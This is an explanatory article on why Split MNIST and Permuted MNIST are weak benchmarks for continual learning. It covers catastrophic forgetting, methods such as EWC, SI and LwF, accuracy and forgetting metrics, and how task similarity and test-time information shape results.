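# Why Split MNIST and Permuted MNIST are weak tests of continual learning, and what a realistic evaluation needs

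## What Split MNIST and Permuted MNIST ask of a model

Continual learning means training one model on data whose distribution changes over time, with little or no access to the earlier data. Most research on it concerns neural networks, programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on the training examples.

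*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) motivates its work with a camera system on a building site that recognizes whether a worker is wearing a safety vest or a hard hat. The superintendent wants it to detect unsuitable footwear too. The simplest option is to collect pictures of footwear and train the existing network on them. But that training changes the same weights that the network uses for hats and vests, and since the new pictures carry no labels for hats or vests, nothing corrects the damage. The network learns to detect footwear but becomes much worse at recognizing hats and vests. Researchers call this sharp loss of performance on earlier data after training on new data catastrophic forgetting. Training on old and new pictures together would avoid it, provided someone kept the old pictures and has the right to use them.

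Forgetting on this scale came as a surprise. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes of new training would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. But when McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, performance on the first set dropped drastically after only a little training on the second. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) argue that the network has enough room for both sets, because it learns both if the training mixes them. Companies tend to get round the problem by periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on all the data, which takes a great deal of computation.

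To compare remedies that use fewer resources, researchers need a stream (the whole sequence of data that the learner receives) that is quick to run and makes forgetting visible. For years they have usually chosen Permuted MNIST or Split MNIST, both made from pictures of handwritten digits. *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Achille and colleagues, 2019) names both as popular benchmarks in the field. Critics doubt that a good score on either one predicts much about how a model will perform on the building site.

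### From one set of digits to many tasks

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of the digits 0 to 9, handwritten by American census workers and high school students. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels. By convention, 60,000 images are for training and 10,000 for testing, or roughly 6,000 and 1,000 per digit. The dataset is easy to classify. *Compete to Compute*, by Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, lists error rates between 1.28 and 1.60 percent for plain networks that had no information about which pixels are next to each other.

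MNIST doesn't change over time, so a continual learning test built on it has to create the change. Split MNIST and Permuted MNIST both do this by dividing training into a sequence of tasks, each with its own data and sometimes its own classes.

Permuted MNIST treats each picture as a list of 784 brightness values, one per pixel. For each new task, the experimenter picks one random reordering of the 784 positions and applies it to every picture, in both training and testing. If the value at position 1 moves to position 530, it moves there in all 70,000 pictures. The labels don't change, so a scrambled seven is still labeled a seven. The network trains on one ordering after another, and then the experimenter tests it on all of them.

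The scrambled pictures look like static to a person, but they are as easy to learn as the originals for a fully connected network, in which every input feeds every unit of the next layer. Such a network has no built-in notion of neighboring pixels. Each task still calls for different weights, at least near the input. The supply of tasks is practically endless, so Permuted MNIST is more a procedure for generating tasks than a fixed benchmark, and setups vary considerably. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used 20 orderings with 1,000 training examples each and showed the network every example once, while other groups used ten orderings and passed over the data 20 times.

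Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks without changing the images. The first task is to tell 0 from 1, the second is to tell 2 from 3, and then come 4/5, 6/7 and 8/9. Each task has about 12,000 training images and 2,000 test images. When training moves on to the second task, the training data no longer includes zeros and ones.

The original Split MNIST is multi-headed, meaning the network has a separate pair of output units for each task, and the task label selects the right pair at test time. When the input is a 3, the network only has to distinguish it from a 2. Later researchers also used single-headed versions, with one set of output units for all tasks. Experiments are now classified as task-incremental, domain-incremental or class-incremental according to what information the model receives at test time.

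### Where the two tests came from

Neither test was originally designed as a general benchmark for continual learning. In 2013 Srivastava and colleagues proposed a network layer in which neighboring units compete and only the strongest passes on its signal. In a side experiment, they trained networks on the MNIST digits 0 to 4, saved the output layer's weights, trained on 5 to 9 with a new output layer, and then restored the saved one to retest the first half. Error on the first half rose from 1.30 to 16.63 percent with standard rectified linear units, from 1.38 to 57.84 percent with older sigmoid units, and from 1.55 to 6.12 percent with the competing units. Restoring the saved output layer amounts to giving each task its own head, so the experiment was a two-task forerunner of Split MNIST.

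Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) introduced pixel shuffling to this line of work in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. They wanted to know whether a network can do what a Spanish speaker does when learning Italian. The speaker already has the concept of a verb in the second person, and mainly needs to attach new words to it without losing the Spanish ones. Shuffling the pixels of MNIST gives a network the same problem in a new format. A network with an internal detector for pen strokes could keep the detector and learn which of the relocated pixels now make up a stroke.

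They used just two tasks, an old pixel ordering and a new one, and trained on the second until the combined error on held-out data from both stopped improving, so they still used old data to decide when to stop. The networks largely managed both tasks. But the first-layer weights of the best network had not noticeably changed between the tasks, which suggests that the upper layers had adapted to what was now an arbitrary jumble of inputs. If the network had re-mapped the pixels, the layers near the input would have changed while the concepts above them stayed stable. The test was originally meant to check whether networks would do this, and on this evidence they did not.

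*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) made Permuted MNIST a standard test of forgetting. The paper introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which keeps the weights that mattered for earlier tasks near their old values. Previous attempts at Permuted MNIST had reached reasonable results on at most two pixel orderings. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a longer sequence and did no further training on a task once its turn was over. With plain training, performance on the first task dropped quickly. Restraining every weight equally preserved the first task better but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, error rates grew only modestly as the number of tasks increased.

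They also measured how far two tasks relied on the same weights in a network with six hidden layers, which bears on the earlier question about concepts. When the shuffle covered only a small square in the middle of the picture, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. When it covered nearly the whole picture, the early layers kept largely separate weights for each task, but the layers near the output still served both. That is closer to the re-mapping that Goodfellow and colleagues had looked for, though in a different network and under a penalty that discourages change. Researchers still test EWC on Permuted MNIST, as Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) did in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*.

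Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced five-task Split MNIST in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), a few months after EWC. Their method, synaptic intelligence (SI), is closely related to EWC. They used separate heads to avoid interference between digits at the output layer when the set of labels changes during training, so the design deliberately removes one source of difficulty. Without protection, their network's accuracy on the first two tasks fell to chance by the time it had seen all ten digits, while with SI it lost only a little. On a ten-task Permuted MNIST, SI scored slightly below a network trained on all the tasks at once and about level with EWC.

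### Four ways to limit forgetting

Regularization methods add a penalty to the training objective for changing weights that were important for earlier tasks. In EWC, after a network has learned task A and moves on to task B, training minimizes

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i} F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $L_B(w)$ is the loss, or error measure, on task B alone when the network has weights $w$. The sum runs over all weights. $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. $F_i$, the Fisher information for weight $i$, estimates how strongly the network's predictions on task A depend on that weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues picture each weight on a spring anchored at its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that matter more. A third task adds a second set of springs. With $\lambda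 = 1$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its $F_i$ is 10 but only 0.0125 if its $F_i$ is 0.1, so training on task B will mostly change the second weight.

The estimate of importance is rough. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on a network that played an Atari game, and found that disturbing the weights the formula rated as irrelevant hurt the score as much as disturbing weights in proportion to their rated unimportance. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. SI uses the same kind of penalty but measures importance differently. Throughout training, it adds up how much each weight's movement lowers the loss, then scales that total by how far the weight moved. MAS (memory aware synapses), a third well-known method in the family, also penalizes changes to important weights.

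Replay methods mix examples of earlier tasks into later training. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested a plain version in which each batch of 128 pictures contained 64 new ones and 64 from a small store. The store held about 1,100 pictures, a size chosen to take up as much memory as the extra numbers that SI keeps. Other replay methods train a second network to generate imitations of the old data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory (GEM) also stores old examples, but uses them to check each proposed change to the weights. If the change would raise the loss on the stored examples of any earlier task, GEM substitutes the nearest change that would not.

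Distillation methods need no old data. In learning without forgetting, or LwF, Li and Hoiem first run the new task's pictures through the old network and record its answers for the old classes. In the building-site example, that would mean recording the hat-and-vest network's outputs for each footwear picture. They then train the network to answer the new task correctly while keeping its old-class answers close to the recorded ones. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the old network as a teacher and the new one as its student, and notes that this mechanism can help if the old and new tasks are similar. Li and Hoiem concede that new pictures may be a poor sample of the old task's domain, but the method worked well in their experiments.

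The fourth family gives each task separate parts of the network. The mildest form is the multi-headed output layer. At the other extreme, progressive networks (Rusu et al., 2016) leave the old network unchanged and add new units beside it for each task. This prevents forgetting of earlier tasks, but the network grows with every task, which is why Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, doubt that such methods truly solve the problem. If someone always tells the system which task it faces, a separate small network per task already prevents all forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that the real challenge is then to outperform those separate networks by sharing what the tasks have in common.

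The families of continual learning methods are not sharply defined. Farquhar and Gal group LwF with methods that change the network's structure, while Zenke and colleagues treat it as a kind of regularization. Van de Ven and colleagues divide the methods into six families.

### Scoring a run

A single number at the end of training gives little information about how performance changed along the way, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed testing the network on every task's test set after it trains on each task. The results form an accuracy matrix, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. The invented example below has three tasks and omits tests on tasks the network has not yet learned.

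| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.94 | 0.96 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, with $T$ for the number of tasks:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j} = \frac{0.70 + 0.84 + 0.98}{3} = 0.84$$

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definition of forgetting. Forgetting on a task is the network's best accuracy on it before the final stage minus its final accuracy, and average forgetting is the mean over all tasks except the last. Task 1 peaked at 0.94 and ended at 0.70, a loss of 0.24. Task 2 went from 0.96 to 0.84, a loss of 0.12. Average forgetting is therefore 0.18.

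Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had used a slightly different quantity, backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on a task with the accuracy right after learning it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} (R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}) = \frac{(0.70-0.90) + (0.84-0.96)}{2} = -0.16$$

The two differ here because learning task 2 improved task 1 from 0.90 to 0.94. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the peak because it also counts the loss of that gain.

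A second network might reach 0.84 on each task and stay there. Its final average accuracy would also be 0.84, and its average forgetting would be zero. But it would never have learned any task as well as the first network learned task 3, and 0.84 is a poor result on data like MNIST. Chaudhry and colleagues call this failing intransigence, and measure it as the shortfall in accuracy on a new task relative to a reference network trained on all the data so far. If the reference scores 0.98 on task 3, the second network's intransigence there is 0.14 and the first network's is zero. A strong penalty on weight changes tends to reduce forgetting but increase intransigence, so a low forgetting score should be reported together with accuracy.

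Accuracies also need to be compared with a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is usually fine-tuning, which means training on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. The upper bound is usually joint training, on the data of all tasks together. Hsu and colleagues ran both on Split MNIST. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, fine-tuning ended at 19.71 percent and joint training at 97.53 percent. The fine-tuning score is about what a network gets if it classifies the last two digits perfectly and the other eight wrong. A method that scores 60 percent on this version has closed about half the gap. In the multi-headed version, fine-tuning ended at 93.46 percent and joint training at 99.52 percent, which leaves only about six points of room to improve on fine-tuning.

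These are bounds only by convention. In that multi-headed comparison, LwF scored 99.60 percent, slightly above joint training's 99.52, though the difference is well within run-to-run variation. The lower bound is even less reliable. Zenke and colleagues' network without protection against forgetting was at chance on two of the five tasks at the end of multi-headed Split MNIST, so its final average accuracy was at most 80 percent. Hsu and colleagues found 93.46 percent for fine-tuning on nominally the same test. Both groups used small networks with two hidden layers and the Adam optimizer. Zenke and colleagues trained for ten epochs on each task and reset the optimizer between tasks, while Hsu and colleagues used wider layers, trained for four epochs on each task and never reset the optimizer. Neither group varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most, but a lower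 bound copied from another paper can be off by more than the gap between fine-tuning and joint training in Hsu and colleagues' results.

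## Choosing how the tasks differ, and why shuffled pixels cause little forgetting

Even with carefully measured bounds, a score depends on how each task differs from the one before it. Permuted MNIST changes the pixel order, while Split MNIST changes the digits. These changes make a network forget for different reasons, and a method that works for one may fail on the other.

Farquhar and Gal call Permuted MNIST an unrealistic best case for continual learning, because new situations in the real world usually look confusingly similar to old ones. One of their examples is a Mars rover that drives onto new, looser soil and must still be able to handle the old terrain. The ground looks somewhat different through its cameras, but rocks still look like rocks. The equivalent of Permuted MNIST would be randomly rewiring all the rover's sensors each time the terrain changed. In another example, one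 hospital trains a system to diagnose disease in its own patients, and a second hospital then refines the system on different patients without access to the first hospital's data. The new patients may be older or sicker, but their symptoms will mostly look familiar.

Farquhar and Gal hypothesize that familiar-looking data cause forgetting because they lead to confident mistakes. Suppose a network has learned the digits 0 to 4 and then receives its first 7. A 7 looks rather like a 1, so the network will probably label it a 1 with near certainty. Training would then make large changes to the weights to correct the mistake, and these would damage what the network had learned about real 1s. A 7 with shuffled pixels doesn't look like any digit the network has seen, so the network's prediction will be less certain and the correction smaller. One of Farquhar and Gal's five requirements for a good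 test is therefore that new data should at least sometimes produce confident predictions of old classes early in training.

### Confidence and gradients at the start of a new task

They checked this on two-task versions of both benchmarks. In the split version, task A was the digits 0 to 4 and task B the digits 5 to 9. In the permuted version, task A was ordinary MNIST and task B was the same pictures with their pixels rearranged in one random order. They used variational continual learning (VCL), a regularization method that keeps a probability distribution for each weight and penalizes departures from the distribution learned on the previous task. They trained the network for 120 passes over task A, then on only 15 batches of 16 pictures from task B.

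To measure confidence they used entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class, and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ when the network spreads it evenly over ten. Early in task B, the average entropy was 0.003 in the split version and 0.453 in the permuted one. The network was practically certain about digits it had never seen before, and much less certain about shuffled ones.

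They also measured the gradients in the final layer, averaged over 100 runs, each with a new pixel order. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and it sets the direction of the next training step. In the early batches, the new data produced much larger gradients in the split version.

Large gradients are a particular problem for regularization methods. Under the EWC formula given earlier, the total gradient on weight $i$ during task B is

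$$\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial w_i} + \lambda F_i\,(w_i - a_i)$$

The left-hand term comes from the new data and grows with the network's errors on them. The right-hand term comes from the penalty and depends only on how far the weight has moved from its old value. At the start of task B no weight has moved, so the penalty exerts no pull. If $\lambda F_i = 10$ and the data push on the weight with a constant force of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.01 before the penalty balances the push. If the force is 1, the weight moves by 0.1.

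The penalty in VCL also starts at zero and grows as the weights depart from their old distribution. Farquhar and Gal found that early in task B the ratio of data gradient to penalty gradient was much higher in the split version. The ratio probably matters more than the gradients' raw size, since they used the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels out overall scale. Farquhar's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), adds that a weak early penalty lets the weights leave the region that suited the old task. The penalty only approximates what the old data required, and he argues that the approximation gets worse once they have left it. He also notes that researchers have since often recognized the shortcomings of Permuted MNIST.

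### How much the confidence argument explains

Farquhar and Gal use a formula to link a network's confidence to the size of its gradients. For a standard classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network classifies a 7 as a 1 with probability close to 1, the gradient is about 1 for the score of "1" and about −1 for the score of "7". If it gives all ten digits equal probability, the gradient is 0.1 for each wrong digit and −0.9 for the right one.

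These two cases are closer than they look. The wrong classes together have probability $1 - p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability of the correct class, and the correct class contributes another $1 - p_{\text{true}}$. The summed size of the gradient is therefore

$$\sum_k |p_k - y_k| = 2\,(1 - p_{\text{true}})$$

With ten classes, the absolute entries of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits sum to 1.8 for an even guess and at most 2 for a confident error, which is only 11 percent larger. The gradient's Euclidean norm differs more, at 0.95 against 1.41, because a confident error concentrates the gradient on two classes. The loss can differ far more, at 2.3 for an even guess and 13.8 if the correct class has a probability of one in a million, but the weight update depends on the gradient.

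The network still favored some digits over others when it saw shuffled pictures. A prediction that puts 83 percent on one digit and 17 percent on another has an entropy of about 0.46, so the typical prediction on a shuffled digit was probably still fairly confident. That confidence has little effect on the sum. If the predictions are unrelated to the labels and the ten digits are equally common, the average probability of the correct class is 0.1 however confident the network is, and the average sum is 1.8.

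So the formula alone explains little, and the argument depends on the measured gradients. The large difference between them has two likely causes. One is the activity of the hidden units. The gradient on a final-layer weight is $p_k - y_k$ multiplied by the activity of the hidden unit that feeds the weight, and real digits probably excite the hidden units more than shuffled ones do, because those units learned to respond to strokes. The other is the labels. In the split version, every picture in task B pushes the scores for 5 to 9 up and the scores for 0 to 4 down, so the pushes add up across a batch. In the permuted version, all ten digits are present, and the pushes on any one score partly cancel. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the new labels rather than from how the pictures look.

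Hsu and colleagues ran both tests in a class-incremental form, in which every pixel ordering has its own ten output units, so Permuted MNIST also brings new labels with each task. When all the output units were present from the start, EWC reached 91.95 percent on Permuted MNIST and 19.76 percent on Split MNIST. New labels alone evidently don't make EWC fail, so the difference in the images must matter a lot. But most of the advantage on Permuted MNIST disappeared when the network gained output units only as new classes arrived. EWC then fell to 26.32 percent on Permuted MNIST, not far above its 19.80 percent on Split MNIST.

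Farquhar and Gal also found evidence against the simplest version of their own account, that Split MNIST is hard only because the new data overwhelm the penalty. If that were so, a stronger penalty should fix it. On single-headed Split MNIST, they multiplied the penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000, and also tried strengthening it only for the first few epochs, but none of this improved performance significantly. They concluded that the penalty pulls in the wrong direction as well as too weakly. Strength alone can't help because a network held rigidly at its old weights still classifies every digit as 0 or 1, while an unconstrained one ends up classifying every digit as 8 or 9, and both score about 20 percent.

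A stronger penalty can help when the network faces an easier question. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) got EWC to 98.64 percent on multi-headed Split MNIST, where several earlier studies had found it weak, by using penalties several orders of magnitude stronger than usual. They explain that telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients almost vanish by the end of each task. EWC computes its importance values from those gradients, so the values are tiny and the penalty is weak unless the researcher raises $\lambda$.

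### Unrelated tasks and large networks

Other work suggests that shuffled tasks interfere little with each other even without a penalty, provided the model is large enough. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, which predicts by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. Training on an input $x_B$ from task B changes the weights by some multiple of $x_B$, so the prediction for an old input $x_A$ changes by the same multiple of the dot product $x_A \cdot x_B$. If the two inputs are perpendicular, the dot product is zero and the old prediction doesn't change.

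Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{p}$ in $p$ dimensions, or about 0.01 when $p$ is 10,000. So if a random transformation turns task A's inputs into task B's in such a space, learning B should barely disturb what the network learned from A.

Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, proved a version of this. Their model has $n$ training examples and $p$ input features, with $p$ much larger than $n$. It is overparameterized, meaning that it has more weights than examples. The labels depend on a smaller number $d$ of hidden factors, and the features are noisy mixtures of those factors. Task B applies a random rotation to task A's inputs and keeps the labels, much as Permuted MNIST does. (Strictly, the transformation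 can include a reflection.) The model learns A and then B with no protection against forgetting. With high probability, the increase in error on task A is at most

$$\left(66\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}} + \frac{12}{p\gamma}\right)\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the strength of the signal in the features relative to the noise, and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the error of a model that always outputs zero. The bound shrinks toward zero as $p$ grows.

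The bound is numerically very loose. Even if the noise term is negligible, the bound falls below the error of a model that always predicts zero only when $p$ is more than 4,356 times $n$. But the effect appeared at much smaller ratios in a simulation with 100 examples and up to 2,000 features. After learning task B, the trained model still beat the always-zero model on task A, and the damage from task B shrank as the number of features grew.

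The 2022 result did not rule out that the model forgot little because it had learned almost nothing about task A. A follow-up, *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025), bounds the error on task A before and after training on B. When there are far more examples than hidden factors and far more features than examples, both errors are small, so the model then learns task A and retains what it learned.

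Goldfarb and Hand's experiments with real networks support the same conclusion. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 to 3,600 units each on ten-task Permuted MNIST. Plain training at the smallest width lost a good deal of accuracy, and SI and EWC recovered much of it. Widening the network, still with plain training, achieved a significant fraction of the same gain. The comparison between methods isn't quite clean, because the plain networks used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the SI and EWC networks didn't. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between plain networks of different widths. A large gain for a new method on Permuted MNIST may therefore partly reflect a narrow baseline network.

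### Partly similar tasks are often the worst

If unrelated tasks interfere little, and identical tasks obviously don't interfere at all, the most forgetting may occur somewhere in between. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked this out for a linear model with two tasks. Task B applies a random rotation to only $m$ of the $p$ dimensions, so the fraction $\alpha = m/p$ measures how different the tasks are. When the model is extremely overparameterized, the worst-case expected forgetting, in suitable units, approaches

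$$\alpha^2\,(1-\alpha)^2$$

This forgetting is zero for identical tasks ($\alpha = 0$) and for completely rotated ones ($\alpha = 1$), and it peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions rotate. When the model has only just enough weights to fit the data, forgetting is instead $2\alpha$. It rises to 2 as the tasks become completely different, because with so few spare weights even random directions overlap.

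They then tested this on images, using Kirkpatrick and colleagues' version of Permuted MNIST, which shuffles only a square of pixels in the middle. When the square is 0 pixels wide the tasks are identical, and when it is 28 pixels wide they are ordinary Permuted MNIST. They trained a network of width 400 with plain gradient descent for 100 epochs per task, without any method to reduce forgetting. The network forgot the most when the square was about 16 to 24 pixels wide, or between a third and three quarters of the image's area, and it forgot less when the whole image was shuffled. Forgetting also peaked at intermediate sizes on EMNIST, a harder dataset of handwritten letters.

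Shrinking the network to a width of 20 made the hump less pronounced, and full shuffling became roughly as hard as partial shuffling. The smaller network could still fit the training data and did about as well on a single task. So the difficulty of standard Permuted MNIST depends on network size as well as on the pixel shuffling. With the wider network, the standard test is easier than versions that shuffle fewer pixels, even though it looks more extreme.

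The linear models are limited to two tasks and predict numbers rather than classes. They have no separate output units, so they have no counterpart to the new labels in Split MNIST. Goldfarb and Hand list split tasks among the extensions left for future work. Most importantly, the input features in a linear model are fixed, whereas a neural network learns features in its hidden layers, and training on a new task can alter the features that an old task relies on.

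Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, studied that missing part. Theorists call training lazy when the hidden features hardly change and the network behaves almost like a linear model, and rich when the features change substantially. Earlier studies disagreed on whether wider networks forget less. Graldi and colleagues trained networks of increasing width under two scaling rules. PyTorch's default rule makes training lazier as the network widens, while the other keeps the amount of feature change the same at every width. Forgetting fell with width only under the default rule, both for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) split into tasks and for a small version of Permuted MNIST. So width reduces forgetting only insofar as it makes training lazier.

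This may also explain why the earlier studies disagreed. One group had found that wider networks forget less, and another that the benefit disappears with longer training. Graldi and colleagues repeated the longer training and found that it moves the network away from the lazy regime, in which a network barely changes its features. However, networks in that regime learn each new task less well. The best overall accuracy came at an intermediate, fairly low level of feature change, which was about the same at every width.

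They also varied the size of the shuffled area in Permuted MNIST. When the tasks were more similar, the network could change its features more before forgetting rose sharply, and the best level of feature change was higher. When tasks have little in common, as with fully shuffled pixels, features from one are of little use for the next, and leaving them alone is a good strategy. A method or network may therefore do well on Permuted MNIST by hardly learning new features, which would work poorly on a stream where tasks could build on each other.

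### A method that wins on one test and loses on the other

The way the tasks differ can reverse the ranking of methods. Van de Ven and Tolias ran each method 20 times on each test, using the same network for every method within a test. The results below are final average accuracies in percent for the task-incremental versions, where the model receives the task label at test time.

| Method | Split MNIST (5 tasks) | Permuted MNIST (10 tasks) |
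|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.19 | 81.79 |
| EWC | 98.64 | 94.74 |
| SI | 99.09 | 94.75 |
| LwF | 99.57 | 69.84 |
| Joint training | 99.66 | 97.68 |

LwF beats both regularization methods and nearly matches joint training on Split MNIST. On Permuted MNIST, it scores 25 points below the regularization methods and 12 points below training that does nothing to prevent forgetting.

LwF relies on preserving the old network's outputs on the new task's pictures. On Split MNIST, for example, the old network scores whether a 2 looks more like a 0 or a 1. A 2 has curves like a 0, and perhaps a slant like some 1s, so preserving these scores preserves the response to curves and slants that the network needs for real 0s and 1s. On Permuted MNIST, the old network receives pixels in an order it has never been trained on, so its outputs are close to arbitrary, and preserving them does little to protect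 its behavior on the old ordering. Van de Ven and Tolias give essentially this explanation, that the random shuffles leave the inputs of different tasks uncorrelated. This is an extreme case of Li and Hoiem's own concern about unrepresentative new pictures.

That explains why LwF doesn't help, but it doesn't fully explain why LwF does worse than fine-tuning. The reason is probably how each method treats the old output units in the multi-headed setup. Fine-tuning trains only the current task's output units and leaves the weights into the old ones unchanged. LwF also trains the old output units to reproduce the recorded answers, which here means adjusting them to match noise. In van de Ven and Tolias's version, the weight on the recorded answers grows with the number of tasks, and by the tenth task they make up 90 percent of the training objective.

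Experiments with stored examples show a similar reversal. On Permuted MNIST, Farquhar and Gal found that VCL worked well with or without a small store of old pictures, while training on the store without VCL's penalty did worse. On single-headed Split MNIST, VCL without the store forgot the old tasks completely, and the store accounted for all of the performance. A researcher who ran only one of these benchmarks would therefore have credited either the penalty or the stored pictures, depending on which benchmark they chose.

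The table also shows that shuffled pixels do cause forgetting. Fine-tuning scores about 16 points below joint training on Permuted MNIST and about 12 points below it on Split MNIST. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets 50 percent on Split MNIST's two-way questions and only 10 percent on Permuted MNIST's ten-way ones. As a share of joint training's above-chance accuracy, fine-tuning loses 25 percent on Split MNIST and 18 percent on Permuted MNIST, even though Permuted MNIST has twice as many tasks.

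### Making similarity part of the design

Goldfarb and Hand are aware of the criticism of shuffled pixels but use them because every permutation task is equally difficult for a fully connected network and the relation between tasks is simple enough to analyze. With natural tasks, a drop in accuracy may mean that the network forgot or that the later tasks were harder. These are good reasons to use shuffled pixels to study the causes of forgetting, but they don't make shuffled pixels a good basis for predicting how a method will do in a hospital.

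It is better to vary task similarity deliberately, which the shuffled square makes easy on MNIST. A researcher can run the same method at several square sizes between 0 and 28, with both a narrow and a wide network, and report the whole curve instead of only the result at 28. A method that helps only at 28 has probably benefited from the tasks having nothing in common. The researcher should also report results on a stream where new classes look like old ones, because the shuffled square never changes the labels and so can't reproduce the conditions that make EWC fail on single-headed Split MNIST.

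Farquhar and Gal's entropy measurement would be a useful routine check on any new benchmark. Before training on each task, the researcher runs the current network on the new data and records how confident its predictions are and how often they are wrong. If most predictions have low confidence, the stream resembles Permuted MNIST and will probably make regularization methods look better than they are. If the predictions are confident and wrong, the stream contains the kind of error that Farquhar and Gal expect in practice. If they are confident and mostly right, the new task adds little, and even fine-tuning may do well.

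## Deciding what the model is told at test time

On Split MNIST, whether the experimenter gives the model the task label with each test image can matter more than the choice of method. EWC scores above 98 percent with the label and about 20 percent without it.

### The three scenarios

Van de Ven and Tolias sort continual learning experiments by the information the model receives at test time. In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task label with every test image. In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the task label and doesn't need it, because every task uses the same set of answers. In class-incremental learning, it doesn't receive the task label and must choose among all the classes seen so far.

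The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* (2022) illustrates this with animals. A model first learns cats and chickens, then dogs and ducks. The task-incremental question about a picture of a dog is "Is it a dog or a duck?" The domain-incremental question is "Is it a mammal or a bird?", since cats and dogs were both the first category in their task. The class-incremental question is "Is it a cat, a chicken, a dog or a duck?"

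The article itself, by van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), gives formal definitions. Each image $x$ has a task $c$ and a label $y$ within that task. In the standard Split MNIST order, a 3 has $c = 2$ (the second task) and $y$ = "second digit of the pair". The function that the model must learn is then

$$\text{task: } (x, c) \mapsto y \qquad \text{domain: } x \mapsto y \qquad \text{class: } x \mapsto (c, y)$$

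The task is an input in the first scenario, plays no part in the second, and belongs to the answer in the third. Any sequence of classification tasks can run in all three forms. For the two MNIST tests, the questions are:

| Scenario | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | It is a 0 or a 1. Which? | This is pixel ordering 4. Which digit is it? |
| Domain-incremental | Is it an even or an odd digit? | Which digit is it, under some unknown ordering? |
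| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | Which digit is it, and which ordering? |

Permuted MNIST fits the domain-incremental form most naturally, and *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) still uses it that way, with 20 orderings. The class-incremental version with ten orderings has 100 classes, because a seven under the first ordering and a seven under the second count as different classes. This version has no obvious practical use, but it helps show why methods fail.

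The scenarios describe only what the model receives at test time. During training, most methods require a signal that one task has ended and the next has begun. EWC, for instance, uses it to compute its importance values. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias recommend that researchers running domain-incremental experiments say whether they provided this signal, since the scenario doesn't imply it.

### Output heads are a separate choice

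Many papers describe their experiments as multi-headed or single-headed instead of naming the scenario. These terms describe the network's output layer, whereas the scenarios describe the information the model gets. A multi-headed network needs the task label to pick the right head, but the label has other uses, and "single-headed" does not specify the scenario.

Single-headed Split MNIST can mean a network with two output units, for even and odd, or a network with ten, one for each digit. The first is domain-incremental, and EWC scores about 64 percent on it. The second is class-incremental, and EWC scores about 20 percent. The ten-unit version becomes task-incremental if the experimenter uses the task label at test time to ignore the output units that don't belong to the task.

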